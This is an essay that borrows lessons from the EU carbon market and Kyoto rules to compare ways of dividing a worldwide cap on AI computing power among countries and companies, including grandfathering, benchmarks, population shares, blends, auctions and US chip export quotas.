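The EU's carbon market opened in 2005 with a trial phase that ran through 2007. Its founding law required governments to give away at least 95 percent of allowances in that phase and at least 90 percent from 2008 to 2012. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands added 60 to 100 percent of the carbon price to the price of electricity, even though they had received nearly all their allowances free.

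The stock market provides separate evidence. In late April 2006 the price of an allowance halved after emissions data showed that companies had more allowances than they needed. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chyong and Mansur, 2013) looked at 552 European stocks and found that those of carbon-intensive and electricity-intensive companies fell, even though cheaper allowances reduced their carbon costs. Investors evidently cared more about lower product prices than about the savings.

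Very little of this windfall was hot air. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, report that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3 percent below the number of allowances, and they attribute part of that gap to real cuts. The other 97 percent of allowances covered companies' actual emissions and brought in most of the money.

Estimates of the total are rougher. In a 2008 report for the environmental group WWF, Point Carbon forecast windfalls of €23 billion to €71 billion for power companies in five countries between 2008 and 2012, assuming carbon prices of €21 to €32. Carbon prices turned out much lower, so the forecast was probably too high. De Bruyn and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Energy Intensive Industry Obtain Windfall Profits Through the EU ETS?*, estimated that refineries, steelmakers and chemical companies gained about €14 billion from 2005 to 2008.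 That estimate depends on separating the effect of carbon costs on product prices from other influences.

Owners of computing power could probably pass on at least as much, because demand for chips already exceeds supply and a worldwide cap would leave no competitors outside it. If the cap added $1 an hour to the rent of an H100, as in the earlier example, free allowances for the 14.4 million H100e in the United States (72 percent of a 20 million cap) would be worth about $126 billion a year.

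### Declining shares

The EU made most power companies buy their allowances at auction starting in 2013. A gentler way to shrink the windfall is to reduce free allowances a little every year. Bornstein and Bedi's grandfathering formula does this by multiplying them by a yearly factor. If the factor is 0.9, the American allocation falls from 14.4 million to 8.5 million after five years, and the worldwide total falls from 20 million to 11.8 million. The governing body can cancel the other 8.2 million or distribute them by a different rule.

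This limits how long the original holders benefit but does not change their ranking, since all of them lose the same percentage. With a factor of 0.9, a company with one chip at the start would eventually collect ten years' worth of free allowances for it, which is longer than the chip is likely to last. A straight-line phase-out over five years (a full allowance in the first year, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2) would give it three years' worth. That is closer to what Knight's argument supports, because it helps owners get some use out of hardware they have already bought but gives them little help in replacing it.

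### Benchmarks

A benchmark rule gives a company a standard number of allowances for each unit it currently produces. A steelmaker, for example, receives allowances for each tonne of steel based on what a relatively clean plant would emit. California sets its benchmark at 90 percent of the industry average, while the EU bases its benchmark on the most efficient tenth of producers. Companies cleaner than the benchmark have allowances left to sell, and dirtier ones have to buy more.

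Bornstein and Bedi prefer this rule for running AI models. They reject equal allocations because OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn customers away if it received no more than a start-up such as Harvey AI. Under their formula,

*allowances = operations run × benchmark electricity per operation × assistance factor*

The assistance factor is normally 1, but the governing body can raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that has broken the rules.

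The formula has a serious flaw if the purpose is to limit computing power. Bornstein and Bedi's proof that companies will compute less treats each company's allocation as fixed, but here the allocation grows with the number of operations. Running one more operation uses up an allowance and also earns one. Let *r* be the benchmark divided by the company's own electricity use per operation. The cost of an extra operation is then

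*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)

instead of *a* + *b*, where *a* is the cost of electricity and cooling and *b* the price of an allowance. In the earlier example, with *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, a company ran 10 units of computation without a cap and 7.1 with a fixed allocation. With a benchmark allocation, the results depend on its efficiency:

| | *r* | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a quarter more electricity than the benchmark | 0.8 | 9.1 |
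| Matches the benchmark | 1 | 10 |
| Uses a fifth less electricity than the benchmark | 1.25 | 11.5 |

A company that matches the benchmark computes exactly as much as it would without a cap, and an efficient one computes more. The table holds *a* constant, although an efficient company would also pay less for electricity. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years, but that only delays the reward. To keep the total fixed, the governing body would have to scale down everyone's allocation to fit under the cap, and each company could still increase its own share by running more.

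Benchmarks would also favour whoever has the newest hardware. For the same computing power, a B200 uses just over half as much electricity as an H100. If each chip supplied half the total computing power and the benchmark were the average electricity use per unit of computing power, B200 owners would receive 39 percent more allowances than they needed and H100 owners 22 percent fewer. Some of that surplus is a fair reward for buying efficient chips. But American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying B200s, so those companies could not earn this reward.

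### Population and a blend

Population is hard to manipulate as a basis for allocating allowances. A country cannot quickly raise its population before a reference date, and official figures change slowly. Many advocates of equal shares in climate policy reason that the atmosphere belongs to everyone. Although chips do not, the scarcity rent comes from the treaty rather than from anything the chips' owners did, so there is a case for spreading it widely.

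The next table divides a cap of 20 million H100e by location. It uses holdings shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, estimated from customs and production records. The United Nations estimates that the two countries had 4.2 and 17.2 percent of the world's people in 2025. The blend divides three-quarters of the allowances by holdings and a quarter by population.

| Million H100e | Holdings, and allowances under grandfathering | Allowances by population | Allowances under the blend |
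|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| China | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Rest of the world | 3.6 | 15.7 | 6.6 |

Allocating allowances by population alone would force American companies to buy 13.6 million allowances or switch off 94 percent of their chips. At $1 an hour each, the allowances would cost them about $119 billion a year. The rest of the world would have 12.1 million more allowances than chips, a surplus more than ten times as large as China's under a 2023 reference date. A rule meant to be fair would create far more hot air than a badly chosen reference date, although the money would go to poorer countries.

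China would not gain much from either rule. For each allowance China gains, the United States gives up more than nine, most of which go to third countries. If the United States wanted to offer China something, it could give up fewer allowances under a cap that covered only the two of them. Together they hold 16.4 million H100e, and a population weight of about 3 percent would give China the same 0.4 million extra allowances as the 25 percent weight in the worldwide blend.

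The result for China also depends on the estimate of each country's computing power. Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts China's share of world computing power at 15 percent and the United States' at about 75 percent. With those figures, dividing the cap by population would raise China's allocation by 0.4 million instead of 1.4 million.

A blend can also change over time. The climate policy proposal "contraction and convergence" starts from present emissions and moves towards equal shares per person over some decades. A compute cap could begin with a small population weight and raise it as the chips in the original census wear out, so that the change would not force any country to switch off working hardware.

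### Auctions, and what Plan A leaves open

In an auction, holders pay for the scarcity rent instead of receiving it free. An auction doesn't need a historical baseline, so a company that hoarded chips gets no extra allowances for them. But rich companies can outbid everyone else, and somebody has to decide who receives the revenue. Within a country, the government can keep the money or distribute it. In an international auction, governments will argue over the revenue instead of the allowances, unless they first agree on a cap for each country.

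The AI Futures Project takes this two-stage approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Countries limit their production of computing power and robots, sell permits to the highest bidders and let companies trade them. The revenue goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. A small group would still own the machines, but everyone would share the proceeds. They add that companies would find the payment harder to dodge than an ordinary tax because they must buy a permit before they build.

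In the scenario, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032, and a robot permit costs around $200,000. If the government gave those permits away, the recipients would get about $16 trillion worth of permits.

But a permit to build does not cover existing chips, so their owners would collect scarcity rent without paying for it, at least for a while. The scenario allows growth of up to fourfold a year. If the total stock grew that fast, existing chips would make up a quarter of it after one year and a sixteenth after two. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, describe the limit as one doubling a year, which would leave existing chips at half the stock after one year and a quarter after two. Under a cap that grows this fast, how new permits are divided soon matters more than how old chips are treated. The owners' advantage would last much longer under a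 frozen cap.

Plan A has no formula for the national caps and leaves them to negotiation. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes political conflicts away when it claims worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". One generally sympathetic reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate and sees no obvious number for the United States and China to settle on. China has more robots, so the United States would object to caps based on current numbers, while a per-person limit would cut into China's lead.

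The interests are reversed for computing power. The United States would do best if allocations were based on current holdings, while China would prefer population or another rule that ignored those holdings. A single agreement covering computing power and robots might therefore be easier to reach than two separate ones, since each country could accept a worse rule on one in return for a better rule on the other. The reviewer suggests leaving robots until a year or two after the main deal, which would simplify the talks but rule out this trade.

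Most other proposals do not divide a total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for AI agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the limits unspecified. The other four would prohibit everyone from doing training runs above a fixed size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations depending on the plan. A uniform ceiling avoids the argument over shares, but it does not limit how many chips anyone can own or how many permitted runs they can do.

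### Two American quotas that ignored past holdings

The United States has written two sets of chip quotas that did not depend on what the recipient already had. The AI Diffusion Rule's default limit, about 50,000 H100s, was the same for most countries (Mayer Brown, 2025). Switzerland's limit per person would therefore have been about 160 times India's. A government could double its quota through an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The extra chips therefore rewarded cooperation rather than size or past purchases.

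The rule handled timing well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that exports would count from 1 January 2025, two weeks before publication, although companies had 120 days after publication to comply. A rush of shipments before the compliance deadline would therefore have used up a country's quota. But chips delivered before January did not count, so early buyers kept their lead.

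Equal quotas are simple, but they would make little sense for dividing a world total. If the 193 members of the United Nations shared 20 million H100e equally, each would get about 104,000, less than 1 percent of what the United States has now. The Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by exempting the United States and its closest allies. The US government abandoned the rule days before companies had to comply, so it doesn't show how such quotas would work in practice. It does show that the strongest party can set equal quotas for others while exempting itself, an arrangement China would probably not accept in a treaty.

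The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits H200 sales to China to half of the exporter's American sales of the same chip, counted from the chip's launch. If American customers have bought 600,000 units, Chinese customers can buy up to 300,000. Chinese customers can't raise the quota by buying early. It grows only when American customers buy more of the same chip, and it stops growing when they switch to a newer one that the exporter cannot sell to China on these terms.

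The one-to-two ratio covers only older and weaker chips, and it permits applications for a licence rather than granting an allowance. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. If the ratio covered all computing power, China could hold 7.2 million H100e against the American 14.4 million, more than three times its present ratio to the United States.

China gains little by leaving such a quota unused. Russia could sell its unused allowances, but China cannot sell an H200 quota, so leaving it unused only means fewer chips in China. Whether China will use the quota is already a practical question. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said China was "rejecting" the H200.

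President Trump allowed the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra. Like an auction, the fee transfers part of the scarcity rent to the public, although a fixed percentage reveals less about what buyers would pay.

### Kyoto's safeguards applied to chips

The Doha limit on purchases was 2 percent of a buyer's own allocation. Under that limit, a United States with 14.4 million allowances could buy only 288,000 more. If China had 880,000 to spare, as the legal count suggests for a 2023 date, it could sell only about a third of them to the United States, its biggest customer.

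A purchase limit would be easier to evade for chips than for carbon, because companies can move or rent computing power. If allowances went to the host state, an American company could build its data centre in a country with a surplus and never buy an allowance. If they went to the owner, a foreign company with spare allowances could install chips and rent them to Americans, including the price of the allowance in the rent. This resembles the way Ukraine turned surplus allowances into project credits. The limit would work only if it also counted computing power that companies use across borders, which would require lease records.

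Expiry rules transfer better from carbon to compute. Companies could not carry Europe's trial-phase allowances past 2007, so the surplus did not loosen the next phase, though the allowances' price fell to almost nothing. The case for expiry is stronger for a cap on operations than it was for carbon. At the rate of improvement cited earlier, an allowance saved for two years would achieve as much as nine do today. A company could save allowances through several quiet years and spend them on one very large training run. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save allowances, which may be reasonable for their goal of reducing electricity use but would be dangerous in a treaty meant to slow AI.

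Expiry has a drawback. A company that economises loses the reward if it cannot find a buyer in time, and it may run pointless work to use up its allowances. There is less to waste under a cap on chip holdings. Each allowance could last as long as the chip it covers and lapse when the owner scraps it, with a new auction for the replacement. This would prevent retired hardware from creating a surplus.

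The Doha rule that most upset Ukraine, which adjusts allocations to recent use, would need more changes to work for compute. It cancelled new allowances above a three-year average of emissions, which is reasonable because emissions change slowly. But China's legal holdings grew sevenfold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. They averaged only 0.57 million H100e across the three year-ends, so the Doha formula would cancel allowances for nearly half the chips China legally held at the end of 2025. A compute treaty would have to use the latest census instead of an average.

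Even then, the United States could use export controls to limit how many chips China holds, then let the next review cancel China's unused allowances. A better rule, similar to Doha's treatment of old allowances, would let China save them for its own future chips but not sell them or rent out computing power that depends on them. This would protect China's room to grow without letting American companies run more chips in the meantime. Those companies would have to switch off 0.88 million H100e under a 2023 baseline date, or Washington would have to insist on a later date.
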